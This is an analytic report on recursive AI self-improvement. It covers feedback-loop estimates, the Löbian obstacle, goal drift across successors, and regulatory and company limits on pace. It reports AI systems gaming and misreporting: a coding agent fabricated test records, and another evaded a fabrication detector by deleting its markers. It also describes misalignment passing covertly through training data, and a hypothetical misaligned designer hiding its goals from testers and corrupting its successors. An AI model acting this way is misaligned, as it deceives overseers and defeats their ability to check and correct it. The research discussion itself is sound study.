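For the response of capability to efficiency, Cunningham and colleagues use Epoch AI's data on how ECI scores rise with training compute. They treat a doubling of efficiency as equivalent to a doubling of training compute. Their estimate of 6.5 means that either doubling adds about 4.5 ECI points. (They define capability as the exponential of ECI, which lets them speak of percentage changes without relying on the index's arbitrary zero.)

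The response of research effort to capability is the hardest of the three values to measure. With the other two at 1 and 6.5, it has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra ECI point has to raise research productivity by about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

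The paper estimates that the actual figure is about 9 per cent a point. It assumes that AI made no difference to engineers' productivity when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, and that the fourfold gain in the Mythos Preview survey is correct. Over the 16 ECI points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, a gain of 9 per cent a point compounds to about fourfold. The product of the three numbers is then about 0.6. A doubling of efficiency adds 4.5 ECI points, which raises research effort by roughly 50 per cent. Research effort would have to double to keep up the pace, so progress on a fixed budget would slow down.

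The weakest part of this calculation is the survey. If the true gain was less than fourfold, as Cunningham and colleagues think very likely, the average over the period was below 9 per cent. The figure may still have been rising during that time, because they expect each point to be worth more than it used to be. Going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

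The polls of October 2026 allow a rough check on the more recent trend. Staff reported that their productivity gain had doubled within a few months. If Anthropic's index was rising by about 29 points a year, it rose by 7 to 10 points in three or four months. Doubling over that range means growth of 7 to 10 per cent per point. Even taken at face value, the most enthusiastic reports from Anthropic's staff imply a rate below 15 per cent per point.

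This response can also be estimated without relying on people's reports of their own productivity. In a simplified version of the model, the response of research effort to capability equals γ × S, where γ is how much extra AI labour one ECI point is worth and S is the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers. Older studies put γ between 0.15 and 0.3. With γ in that range, a company would have to devote between half and all of its research spending to running AI researchers to reach the threshold of 0.15. Companies don't publish this share, but the 100-fold growth at OpenAI suggests that it is rising quickly, though probably from a very low level. If γ is higher for today's models than those studies suggest, the loop could pass the threshold at a lower share.

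### Two conditions instead of a product

In Cunningham and colleagues' loop, a strong link can make up for a weak one. This isn't possible in Tadepalli's task-based model, because AI must both learn new research tasks (capability) and become cheaper to run on the ones it can already do (efficiency).

Nobody has published a full list of research tasks showing which ones AI can do, so Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizons. He assumes that a model can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. He uses 96 tasks that METR timed skilled people doing to estimate how research work is distributed across tasks of different lengths. On his estimate, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that people still do. If people start with half the work, one doubling leaves them with 20 per cent of the total and another leaves them with 8 per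 cent.

The returns for capability are:

r_C = (k × s × g_h) / ((1 − σ) × g_R)

The time horizon's logarithmic growth rate, g_h, is 1.93 a year, so the horizon doubles about every 131 days. Some of this growth comes from larger training runs, which a fixed budget rules out, so Tadepalli multiplies g_h by s, the 46 per cent that he attributes to software. The constant k, 1.31, converts a longer horizon into a smaller share of work for people. In the denominator, g_R is the growth rate of research staff, 0.86 a year. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is 0.61.

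These numbers give capability returns of 3.45, well above the threshold of 1, but with a 95 per cent interval of 0.60 to 8.22. Efficiency returns are only 1.07, with an interval of 0.45 to 2.52. At that estimate, doubling cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, just above the doubling needed to sustain the process.

Efficiency is the lower of the two in 80 per cent of Tadepalli's simulations. Acceleration becomes self-sustaining in none of the simulations where efficiency growth is in the slowest fifth of the range he considers, and in 85 per cent of those where it is in the fastest fifth. His sources' estimates of this rate differ by more than a factor of ten. One study, based on the falling price of running open models, implies that efficiency grows 3.2-fold a year. Another, which counts only improvements that work equally well on small and large computers, implies growth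 of about 9 per cent a year. The lower figure may be more relevant for a designer with a fixed set of chips, and it would reduce efficiency returns to about 0.1.

The capability estimate of 3.45 is also less certain than it looks. METR chose its tasks to test AI models, so the tasks may not represent how researchers spend their time. If AI research includes more very long tasks than METR's set does, a given increase in time horizon would automate less of it than the estimate implies. Tadepalli also assumes that a task's length determines how hard it is for AI, but choosing a promising research direction may take a person ten minutes and still be too hard for a model that can program for a day.

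### Why the two calibrations disagree

Both papers put the returns to research on efficiency close to 1. They differ mainly in how much research effort a better AI adds.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much AI has added so far, while Tadepalli's condition concerns the long run, when AI does nearly all the work. Suppose AI labour currently accounts for a tenth of total research effort. Doubling its efficiency then adds at most about 10 per cent to the total. If AI labour later accounts for almost all of the effort, the same doubling almost doubles the total. The loop can therefore be too weak to sustain itself today and still become strong enough later, even if research stays equally hard. On this reading, the two papers are compatible. Cunningham and colleagues put the loop's current strength at about 0.6, and Tadepalli estimates that it is heading for something close to 1.

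They also rely on different evidence. Cunningham and colleagues don't specify how AI contributes to research, so they need a direct measure of its contribution, but they have only surveys. Tadepalli can use years of data on time horizons and efficiency, but has to make assumptions about how tasks fit together. Leaving out experimental compute makes a self-sustaining acceleration look more likely than it is, while leaving out superhuman judgement does the opposite.

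METR's assessment is mildly reassuring about one of these omissions from Tadepalli's model. METR saw no signs that a shortage of experimental compute was about to stop progress at Anthropic, and it presumably would have if that were the case. But Anthropic could keep buying chips during those 12 months, so the finding doesn't show what would happen on a fixed supply.

### Is the loop five to ten times too weak?

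The writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical than either paper. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published in September 2026, he argued that the feedback from AI to its own development was five to ten times too weak to sustain an explosion. In Cunningham and colleagues' terms, a shortfall of that size would make the product of the three numbers 0.1 to 0.2 rather than 0.6, and each ECI point would raise research productivity by only 1.5 to 3 per cent. Naam also saw no improvement in how well OpenAI's models did on real research tasks.

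METR's findings came out two months later and included models that Naam could not have known about. Its central estimates imply that AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast. At about 29 points a year on Anthropic's index, a return of 1.5 to 3 per cent a point means that AI would have made Anthropic's research effort 1.5 to 2.4 times as large over the year. (This assumes that a point on Anthropic's index is worth about as much as one on Epoch AI's.) If extra effort translated fully into extra speed, a loop ten times too weak to sustain itself would produce slightly less than METR's estimated speed-up, while one five times too weak would produce more.

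However, some research effort always goes into duplicated work. If quadrupling the effort only doubles the speed, making progress 1.7 times as fast takes about 2.8 times the effort, which is more than even a loop five times too weak to sustain itself would supply. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the effort required is probably even higher. Naam's range therefore looks too pessimistic if METR's central estimates are right. At the low end of METR's range, where overall progress is only 1.3 times as fast, AI's contribution would be a speed-up of about 1.2 times, and Naam could still be right about the size of the shortfall.

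The loop could be stronger than Naam thought and still be too weak to sustain itself. METR's doubling is compatible with a return of either 10 or 15 per cent a point, depending on how much work researchers duplicate and how quickly the problems get harder. METR's access may have given it a better idea of both, but the public version of its assessment leaves out most of the relevant evidence.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest figures that companies could publish without revealing their methods, such as the growth of algorithmic efficiency, the share of technical advances that AI produces, and the split of research spending between people, experiments and running AI. A company could also randomly give some teams extra AI labour or computing power and compare the teams' progress. A cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more they could achieve with twice the researchers,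 twice the chips, or both. Their answers would have the usual weaknesses of a survey, but would at least concern a team's progress rather than how productive one person feels.

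## What can go wrong when a system is given resources to improve itself?

So far, this report has counted a step as a success if the successor is more capable than its designer. But the successor also controls the next month of work and the next 1,000 chips, so any fault in its goals affects everything built afterwards. The designer can't rule out such faults by predicting every decision the successor will make. If a designer with capability 100 could do that for a successor with capability 110, it could make those decisions itself, and its own capability would already be 110.

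Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares call this the Vingean principle in a paper that MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises. It means that a designer needs general reasons to trust its successor. The LessWrong article *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue, the program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess. Its programmers didn't know which moves it would make, but they knew how it searched through possible moves, which gave them good reason to believe that it would play competently to win.

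Deep Blue is an easy case because the rules of chess define winning and the program couldn't rewrite itself. A successor that designs AI systems has a much vaguer goal, and it can change the methods that gave its designer reason to trust it.

### A machine that waits for proof

In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) proposed a system that changes itself only when it can prove that the change is worthwhile. The machine starts with one program for acting in the world and another that searches for such proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its code and what is known about its environment. They also include a utility function, which defines what the machine should maximise and takes into account the computing resources it uses.

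The proof searcher looks for new code and a proof that switching to it now brings more utility than keeping the old code. When it finds both, the machine switches. The new code can replace anything, including the proof searcher.

The machine could keep its old code and go on searching, so the proof also has to show that switching now is better than waiting. Suppose the machine finds a change worth 5 points, but making it would rule out a change worth 10 that the machine would otherwise find tomorrow. The proof then fails and the machine waits. Schmidhuber concludes that every change the machine makes is the best available, given its axioms, its resources and the way it searches.

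A Gödel machine must ignore any improvement whose benefit it cannot prove. Kurt Gödel showed that every consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and Schmidhuber accepts that in some environments the machine would never find a proof. A real machine would also have limited time and memory for finding proofs. Requiring proof is a severe restriction for modern AI, where researchers usually find out whether a training method works by trying it. Given a month and 1,000 chips, a strict Gödel machine might spend the whole month searching for proofs and change nothing.

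The proof also covers only the utility function as written. If that function omits something people care about, the machine may correctly prove that a harmful change increases utility.

A less demanding version requires proofs only of particular properties. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin argues that self-modifying programs should attach a proof to each modification, and that progress in software verification and language models makes this idea worth revisiting. Proving that a change respects a limit on which files a program can open should be much easier than proving that no better change exists.

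### Why a designer can't vouch for its twin

A designer that relies on proofs has trouble approving even a successor that reasons exactly as it does, which should be the easiest kind to trust. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) describes this difficulty, known as the Löbian obstacle after the logician Martin Löb. The paper studies designers that approve very similar successors, which approve similar successors in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles.

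*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes a designer that has a safe default action, such as doing nothing. A component that the designer doesn't fully trust suggests other actions. Each suggestion must come with a proof, in some formal system T, that it is at least as good as the default. The designer checks the proof and acts on the suggestion only if the proof is valid; otherwise it takes the default action. People can accept this design because they believe that whatever T proves is true, and so that the designer will never do worse than the default.

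Now the designer wants to install a successor that works the same way and also uses T. It tries to repeat the people's argument inside T:

1. From the successor's code, it proves that the successor will either take its default action or have a proof in T that its action is at least as good.
2. To conclude that the action really is at least as good, it needs a principle of trust, which is that if T proves a statement, the statement is true.
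3. Applied to the statement "0 = 1", the principle says that if T proved 0 = 1, then 0 would equal 1. Since 0 doesn't equal 1, T can't prove that it does. T has now proved that it contains no contradiction.
4. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a system of this kind can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so its proofs are worthless.

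By Löb's theorem, if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true" for some statement φ, then T proves φ. Let φ be the statement that every action open to the successor is at least as good as the default. A designer that trusts T about φ can then prove φ, so it would approve even a successor that destroys its own chips.

Without the principle of trust, the designer avoids this disaster but can't approve the successor, even if the successor is obviously safe. Fallenstein and Soares show that a Gödel machine has the same problem. It even has trouble proving that a change is better than no change, because it can't rule out that its current proof system is inconsistent. An inconsistent system can prove anything, so the unchanged machine might approve the best possible action by luck, and the machine can't prove that the change would do better than that.

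The trouble also arises outside formal logic. Suppose an AI wants a button pressed and doesn't care when. It reasons that if it doesn't press the button now, its later self will either press it or have a good argument that the button will get pressed anyway, so it does nothing. Its later self reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. The AI trusts its successor too easily, whereas the Löbian obstacle keeps a more careful designer from trusting its successor at all.

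### Partial ways around the obstacle

One solution is for each successor to use a slightly weaker proof system. Let T₀ be the standard axioms of set theory, and let each higher-numbered system add the principle that the one below it can be trusted. A designer using T₇ can approve a successor using T₆, which can approve one using T₅, and so on down to T₀. This allows seven rewrites. Raising capability a hundredfold in steps of 10 per cent takes 49 rewrites, so the designer would have to start with T₄₉. The starting system can allow any finite number of rewrites, but someone has to choose that number in advance.

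Fallenstein later found an endless series of proof systems in which each can prove that the next is reliable about certain statements. These include claims that something is true at every moment, if a computer could check them up to any given moment. "The AI does not destroy the world" is such a claim if the environment is computable. A designer can therefore keep approving rewrites indefinitely for some purposes, though Fallenstein and Soares still considered the general problem unsolved.

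*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the successor think but not act. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite. Another approach replaces certainty with probability. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* describes an early version by Paul Christiano, but Fallenstein and Soares report that it runs into the procrastination paradox. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents reason about themselves, and proposes two that avoid the obstacle.

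In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) define trust without mentioning proofs. A designer trusts its successor if it wouldn't choose to modify the successor when given the chance. Their paper shows that, under certain conditions, an agent that maximises expected utility never strictly prefers to modify itself. In the first result, the agent plans all its future decisions in a single calculation. That leaves nothing for a later version to work out, so the problem of trusting a more capable mind doesn't arise.

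In Demski and colleagues' second result, the agent makes one decision at a time, but they have to assume that its decisions already fit together. They give an example of what can go wrong otherwise. An agent chooses twice between a red and a green button and forgets its first choice. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it expects its other choice to be red, it chooses red too and gets only $5. They call the assumption that rules this out "bold and unjustifiable", and describe their theorems as sketches. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), the earlier results applied only to limited sorts of decision-making, such as aiming for an outcome that is good enough.

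AI companies have built successors despite these problems, because they rely on tests rather than proofs. The Löbian obstacle prevents a certain kind of guarantee, so it matters most to anyone who wants certainty before handing over control. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) instead accepts approximate trust over a limited period. It argues that a self-improving model would still need an accurate picture of how it processes information, where it makes mistakes and how it would respond to being changed.

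Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that even if a system has a valid safety certificate today, no algorithm can determine in general whether it will still be safe after its next self-modification. Only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing could keep its certificate. Having a second AI supervise the first doesn't solve the problem, because a supervisor capable enough for the job would need a supervisor of its own.

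Gumbau Mezquita's argument uses Rice's theorem, as Yampolskiy's did, and has the same weakness, because a designer can limit itself to changes it knows how to check. He also accepts that one fixed, finite system can in principle be verified at one moment, though perhaps not in a practical amount of time. A designer could therefore check its successor again at every step. Both options reduce what the designer gains from a fixed budget, since it either passes over improvements it can't check or spends chips on checking its successors.

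### How small errors add up

If designers can't guarantee that a successor has exactly the right goals, small errors can compound over many steps. If each successor keeps 99 per cent of what was right about its designer's goals, about 90 per cent is left after ten steps (0.99¹⁰) and about 37 per cent after a hundred (0.99¹⁰⁰). To have 90 per cent left after a hundred steps, each successor would have to keep about 99.9 per cent.

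This calculation treats goals as a single quantity that shrinks by the same proportion at each step, and it assumes that nobody repairs the damage. If each step loses 1 per cent of what is intact but also restores a tenth of what is missing, fidelity never falls below about 91 per cent. But errors may become harder to catch as the systems become harder to understand, and then a good record over the first few steps is weak evidence about a long series. If the loss is 1 per cent in the first step and grows by a tenth of a percentage point with each further step, 86 per cent is left after ten steps, which is close to the original case, but only about 0.2 per cent is left after a hundred.

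It also isn't clear what "99 per cent of the right goals" means. The missing 1 per cent could be a harmless quirk or the part that makes a system accept correction. The same numbers are easier to interpret as probabilities. If each successor has a 1 per cent chance of being seriously misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers didn't intend, a series of a hundred has a 37 per cent chance of containing no such system. This assumes the chance is the same at every step and doesn't depend on earlier steps.

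The length of a step matters too. If each step preserves 99 per cent, a year of monthly steps leaves 89 per cent and a year of weekly steps leaves 59 per cent. Fewer, larger steps would help only if the error in each step didn't grow with its size.

### Traits that pass through training data

A designer can pass on traits unintentionally, because successors often learn from text that earlier models wrote. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues tested this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They told a model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained a copy of the original model on those numbers. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent, although the numbers had nothing to do with owls.

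More worrying traits also passed to the copy. When earlier training had misaligned the model that wrote the numbers, the copy sometimes gave harmful answers to ordinary questions, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations. Filtering the data for visible signs of a trait may therefore not prevent the copy from acquiring it.

The effect mostly disappeared when the two models had different starting weights. Cloud and colleagues proved that when two models have the same starting weights, a small enough training step on one model's outputs can't move the other further away from it. So the risk is probably greater when a designer makes its successor by retraining a copy of itself than when it trains a new model from scratch. Retraining a copy is also among the quicker ways to take a self-improvement step.

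Later work suggests that the transfer is fragile. In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2025), Simon Schrodi and colleagues traced it mainly to a few places in the text where models with different biases would have chosen different words or numbers. Ignoring those places in training mostly removed the transfer, and rephrasing the prompts usually suppressed it. These experiments covered a single transfer, so they don't show whether a trait would grow, fade or stay the same over ten generations. The same mechanism could presumably also pass on good traits.

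### Higher scores without better systems

A designer also has to choose between possible successors, usually by comparing test scores. If a change raises the score without making the system better, the designer will tend to keep it and build on it.

Jenny Zhang and colleagues describe in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) a system of coding agents that rewrite their own code. One agent produced a false record of having run tests on its code. The researchers then asked the system to reduce such fabrications and scored it with a program that looked for them. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers the program needed to detect fabrications, without fixing the problem. The researchers discovered this because they had kept a readable record of every change.

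Scores can mislead even when the designer doesn't cheat. Suppose a designer tries 100 changes that have no effect, and chance alone moves each test result up or down by about 1 per cent. On average, the best of the 100 will look about 2.5 per cent better than the original, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2 per cent better. A faster designer can run more trials and so report a larger gain without having improved anything. Two older models seemed to make progress in the NanoGPT speedrun for this reason. Re-running a result 40 times, as METR did there, cuts the random variation by a factor of about six but takes 40 times as much computing power.

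Stronger models could be better at finding loopholes or at understanding what people want from them. In the speedrun, the competition's maintainer would have accepted a slightly larger share of Claude Opus 4.8's improvement than of GPT-5.5's. This gives no sign that the stronger model relied more on tricks, but two models are too few to show a trend. A real improvement can also mask losses elsewhere, as when the small system in *RSI-Env* got better at factual questions but worse at graduate-level science.

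### What acceleration adds

A misaligned system or a misleading test would be a problem even if AI progressed slowly. Ord lists four reasons why recursive self-improvement could make AI more dangerous:

- It would probably speed up the development of AI capabilities more than safety research, deliberation inside companies and society's ability to understand and respond.
- A single misaligned AI could deliberately corrupt all the systems that come after it.
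- Each new release would be a larger jump, so society would lose the chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems.
- A company a few months ahead of its rivals would have a larger lead in capability, which makes it more likely that the winner takes all.

Three of these problems follow from doing more in the same time. Suppose each step raises capability by 10 per cent. Over three months, monthly steps would raise capability by a third, while weekly steps would raise it to about three and a half times its starting level. At the weekly pace, a safety study that takes three months would describe a system far weaker than the current one. A rival three months behind would face the same gap, and so would the public if the company released a model every three months.

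These three dangers don't depend on an intelligence explosion, since even an acceleration that soon dies out would cause them for a while. How serious they become depends partly on what companies do. More frequent releases would keep the jumps smaller, though the public would have less time to learn from each one. If improvements spread quickly to rivals, as Hanson expects, the leader may never get far ahead.

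Deliberate corruption is a different kind of danger because one failure could be enough. The earlier calculation assumed that later designers could repair some of the errors they inherit, but a misaligned designer could prevent those repairs by training its successors to share its goals and hiding this from the people who test them. Acceleration makes this easier because people do, or have time to read, a smaller share of the work. It would be hardest where people or independent systems still choose the training data and run the tests.

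Sunehag points out that AI agents working together have to spend effort organising themselves, and that this can produce shared commitments and goals nobody assigned, including keeping the group going. He therefore wants agents trained to leave decisions about their organisation to their users. If a company uses thousands of agents as its designer, the group's goals could shape the successor, even if each agent's own goals were acceptable at the start.

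### Would an AI want a better successor?

*AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), by the law professor Peter Salib, argues that people worry too much about AI systems choosing to improve themselves, because an AI has the same reason to fear a more capable successor as people do. If the successor has different goals, it may act against its designer and be powerful enough to succeed. An AI that cares about its own goals and doesn't know how to align a successor should therefore refuse to build one. Good raised a similar possibility about selfish machines in 1962.

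The Löbian obstacle gives Salib some support, since it shows how hard it is to be certain about even a very similar successor. But an AI, like a person, can go ahead without certainty. It might accept some risk if it thought a rival would build a more capable system anyway.

The argument also assumes that the AI has lasting goals of its own, recognises the danger and is free to refuse. Today's models already write code and run experiments for their successors because people ask them to. They may lack such goals, or training may have made helpfulness one of their strongest goals. An AI could also begin with changes that seem to leave its goals alone, such as better tools or faster code, and underestimate their combined effect.

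Even if Salib is right, the protection ends once an AI learns to align successors with itself. A misaligned AI would then have strong reason to build a better version, which would share the goals that people had failed to correct. His argument is most reassuring if AI systems learn to improve themselves and recognise the risk well before they learn to align their successors.

### Can safety research speed up too?

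If AI speeds up research, it might speed up safety research too. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides some evidence that it can. The study, connected with Anthropic's fellowship programme, examined AI agents that propose training methods and data to correct a model's faults. The agents tried to improve several safety benchmarks at once without much loss of general ability.

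The study covered ten kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training). The agents' best methods significantly reduced the failures they targeted. These methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer test conversations and on models up to 4.7 times as large. The extra tests matter because an agent told to improve a benchmark might learn to game it instead of reducing the failure it measures.

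Starting the agents with people's ideas didn't improve the results. Chen and colleagues suggest that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. That seems plausible for this kind of task, but people had already done much of the difficult work by identifying the failures and building tests for them. We can learn little from the result about failures that nobody has noticed, or about a system that behaves well because it recognises the test. Success at correcting a model 4.7 times as large is also far from enough reason to trust a successor that understands the tests better than its examiners do.

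AI seems to speed up research most where results are easy to check, and it is easier to check whether a training run is faster than whether a model is honest. Safety research could therefore fall behind capabilities research even if AI helps with both. Anthropic's earlier experiment with weak supervisors had a similar limit, since the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

Some safety work can't go much faster because people have to do it. Suppose half of the time needed to make a new system safe goes into research that AI can do ten times as fast, and the other half into people weighing the evidence and deciding what to do. The whole process becomes only about 1.8 times as fast, so safety falls behind if capabilities research becomes three times as fast.

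Safety research by AI also depends on the AI being trustworthy. A misaligned researcher could do poor work on purpose, or find a training method that makes the next model look safer than it is. People can guard against this by checking its results with other models and with tests it hasn't seen. The agents' success on held-out tests shows that such checks are feasible for known failures. But on a fixed budget, checking takes chips that the designer could use to improve its successor, so a company in a race has a reason to check less.

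## Can limits on resources and pace keep self-improvement safe?

A company that takes time to check each successor AI risks falling behind rivals that don't. A limit on every company would reduce that risk. Ord lists possible forms, including speed limits on how much capability may rise in a month, enforced pauses when AI reaches certain levels, bans on some approaches to self-improvement, and closer monitoring. A cap on resources looks simpler than any of these, because people can count chips. But how much a cap restrains self-improvement depends on what it applies to.

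### A cap on each step, or on all of them

Suppose a regulator caps each step at 1,000 chip-months, the work of 1,000 chips for a month, but doesn't limit the number of steps. If the work can be divided finely enough, a company with 30,000 chips can use its allowance for a step in a day. It could then move from monthly to weekly or even daily steps, and grow faster as a result, without exceeding the cap.

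The regulator could instead cap the total, say at 12,000 chip-months. If every step uses 1,000, the company gets 12 steps, and gains of 10 per cent take capability from 100 to about 314. But a designer can also reduce the chip-months each step needs. If each step uses 10 per cent less than the one before, the steps use 1,000, 900, 810 and so on, which never add up to more than 10,000. The company could then take any number of steps without reaching the cap. This is Ord's Zeno condition again, applied to chip use instead of time.

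In practice, each step presumably needs some minimum amount of compute. If the minimum is 100 chip-months, the company can take 51 steps and capability reaches about 12,900. That is about 41 times the capability the same cap allowed when every step used 1,000 chip-months.

A minimum time between steps is harder to get around through efficiency. If each step must take at least a month, there can be at most 12 steps a year, however few resources each one uses. This limit rules out a singularity but still allows faster-than-exponential growth.

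### Why a cap on chips weakens

Algorithms improve, so the same chips do more work every year. If efficiency triples each year, 1,000 chips do the work of 3,000 after one year and 9,000 after two. To keep the amount of work constant, a regulator would have to cut the allowance to about 111 chips after two years.

Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* cites a higher estimate from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of about a fourfold gain per year at a single company with people doing the research. At that rate, 1,000 chips would do the work of 16,000 after two years. The essay also considers automated research, which would raise the two-year figure to about 23,000 chips if it made the yearly gain a fifth larger, and to 64,000 if it doubled the yearly gain.

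A strict cap might work better than these numbers imply. Many past improvements worked best on large computers, and efficiency at small scale seems to have grown only about 1.5-fold a year. At that rate, 1,000 chips would do the work of 2,250 after two years, though a company under a strict cap might look harder for efficiency gains at small scale.

A cap on chips also leaves the software feedback loop intact, but it prevents a company from making up for a weak loop by buying more hardware.

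### A wait before the successor takes over

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called for a law setting a minimum time between steps. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help advance the next frontier models, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Safety work would be exempt. Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day version. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei compares the wait to a nuclear reactor's control rod because it gives people time to study a model before it is used to help build another.

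The effect of a wait depends on how long a successor takes to build. The table shows how many steps fit into a year.

| Time to build a successor | No wait | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 4.1 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 3.0 |
| 1 day | 365 | 24 | 4.0 |

Because large training runs take about three months, Anthropic's 14-day wait hardly slows the self-improvement loop. A 90-day wait would halve the number of steps in a given period. The 14-day wait would matter much more if AI cut the time needed to build a model to days.

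The old designer can keep working while its successor waits, so a wait costs less progress than the table suggests. Suppose a designer adds 10 per cent of its own capability every month for as long as it is in charge. With a new designer each month, capability goes from 100 to 314 in a year. With a new designer every three months, it reaches 286, which is only 9 per cent lower. If a designer instead adds 50 per cent a month, the figures are about 13,000 and 3,900, so the wait removes 70 per cent of the final capability. It therefore does little when feedback is weak and a lot when feedback is strong. (This assumes that the old designer doesn't run out of improvements it can find. If it does, waiting costs more.)

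Anthropic's rule applies to newly trained models that advance the frontier, so it apparently would not stop a designer from rewriting its own scaffold every few hours. Those rewrites may quickly stop producing gains, but the rule does not guarantee that.

### Limits on capability itself

Amodei prefers capability thresholds to caps on computing power. According to Diario TI's summary, a regulator could block a company from training or deploying a model above a certain capability level unless safety had improved to match. A qualified agency would set the levels, and Amodei doesn't propose specific ones.

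Such a threshold keeps its meaning as algorithms improve, which is its main advantage over counting chips. But it needs a measure of capability, and the available scales give different sizes for the same gain. Suppose a regulator wanted Anthropic to return to its pace before the recent acceleration, which was about 15.5 points a year, or 1.3 a month, on the company's own index. Claude Mythos Preview scored about 8 points above the model released two months earlier, so that single model would have used up six months' allowance.

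A company also can't know a model's exact score until it has trained the model. So a monthly speed limit would mostly mean holding back finished models, which would achieve little if the company could still use them internally to build the next one. Amodei's proposed law would address this by requiring a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model, starts using it internally, or releases it.

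Ord warns that the behaviour of a feedback loop can depend on very small differences, while measurements of intelligence are rough and noisy. A regulator who tried to set a threshold just below the point of runaway growth would probably set it in the wrong place. A threshold far below that point would be safer but would also stop more harmless work.

Other proposals need less measurement. A company could report its generation times, and a regulator could check them against dated records of its training runs. Reporting wouldn't slow the loop by itself, but it would show regulators whether the loop was getting shorter. Another option is to ban full self-improvement, in which an AI builds its successor with no human involvement. Freedom Bunker quotes Amodei as calling this practice "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do". The ban would have to define what the person involved must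 know and be able to stop, because otherwise a company could comply by having someone approve each step without understanding it.

### The companies' own thresholds

AI companies have written thresholds for automated research into their safety policies. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes the two conditions for meeting the threshold in the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in July 2026. First, Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. Second, the acceleration must plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from growth in computing power or other inputs.

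Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by the time Anthropic reaches this threshold, it plans to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development and to have made its AI harder to steal. These measures could stop a thief or expose a misbehaving model, but they don't limit how quickly one model can build the next.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds for self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if, compared with 2024, it helps each researcher as much as a strong mid-career research engineer would. OpenAI must then have stronger security in place. A model reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research, or if it brings a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time that took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI would then halt further development until it had specified adequate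 safeguards.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one if its use makes AI progress substantially faster than in the past, and the higher one if it can do, at a similar cost, the work of any Google team that improves AI. Both thresholds call for tighter security around the model's weights. The two companies revise these documents, so the wording may have changed.

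Progress at twice the old rate is enough to meet Anthropic's threshold, but OpenAI's upper threshold requires five times the old rate. OpenAI's threshold also affects pace most directly, since it is the one that calls for a halt.

### Did Anthropic cross its threshold?

Since early 2026, Anthropic and METR have disagreed about the risks from automated research. In May, METR found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion that these risks were low. METR criticised the staff survey and objected that the report didn't account for how much AI could speed up research before automating all of it.

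In its next report, in August, Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had reached the threshold. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but considered it "plausible" that those models had already crossed the threshold. The next day, Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded from METR's findings and the wording of the policy that Anthropic had crossed it.

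Anthropic changed its position within days. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traces the change through the company's investor filings. In an amended prospectus, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In a further amendment on 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" and not on what it had observed from current models. The day before, it had published a system card, a document on a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Mythos 5.2, which it said had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

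Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's future research. The policy counts expected progress as well as observed progress, so Anthropic didn't have to wait for a particular model to qualify. Including expected progress seems sensible for an early warning, but outsiders will find the decision harder to check because it relies on the company's forecasts. The evidence METR saw might not have settled the matter either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure about it.

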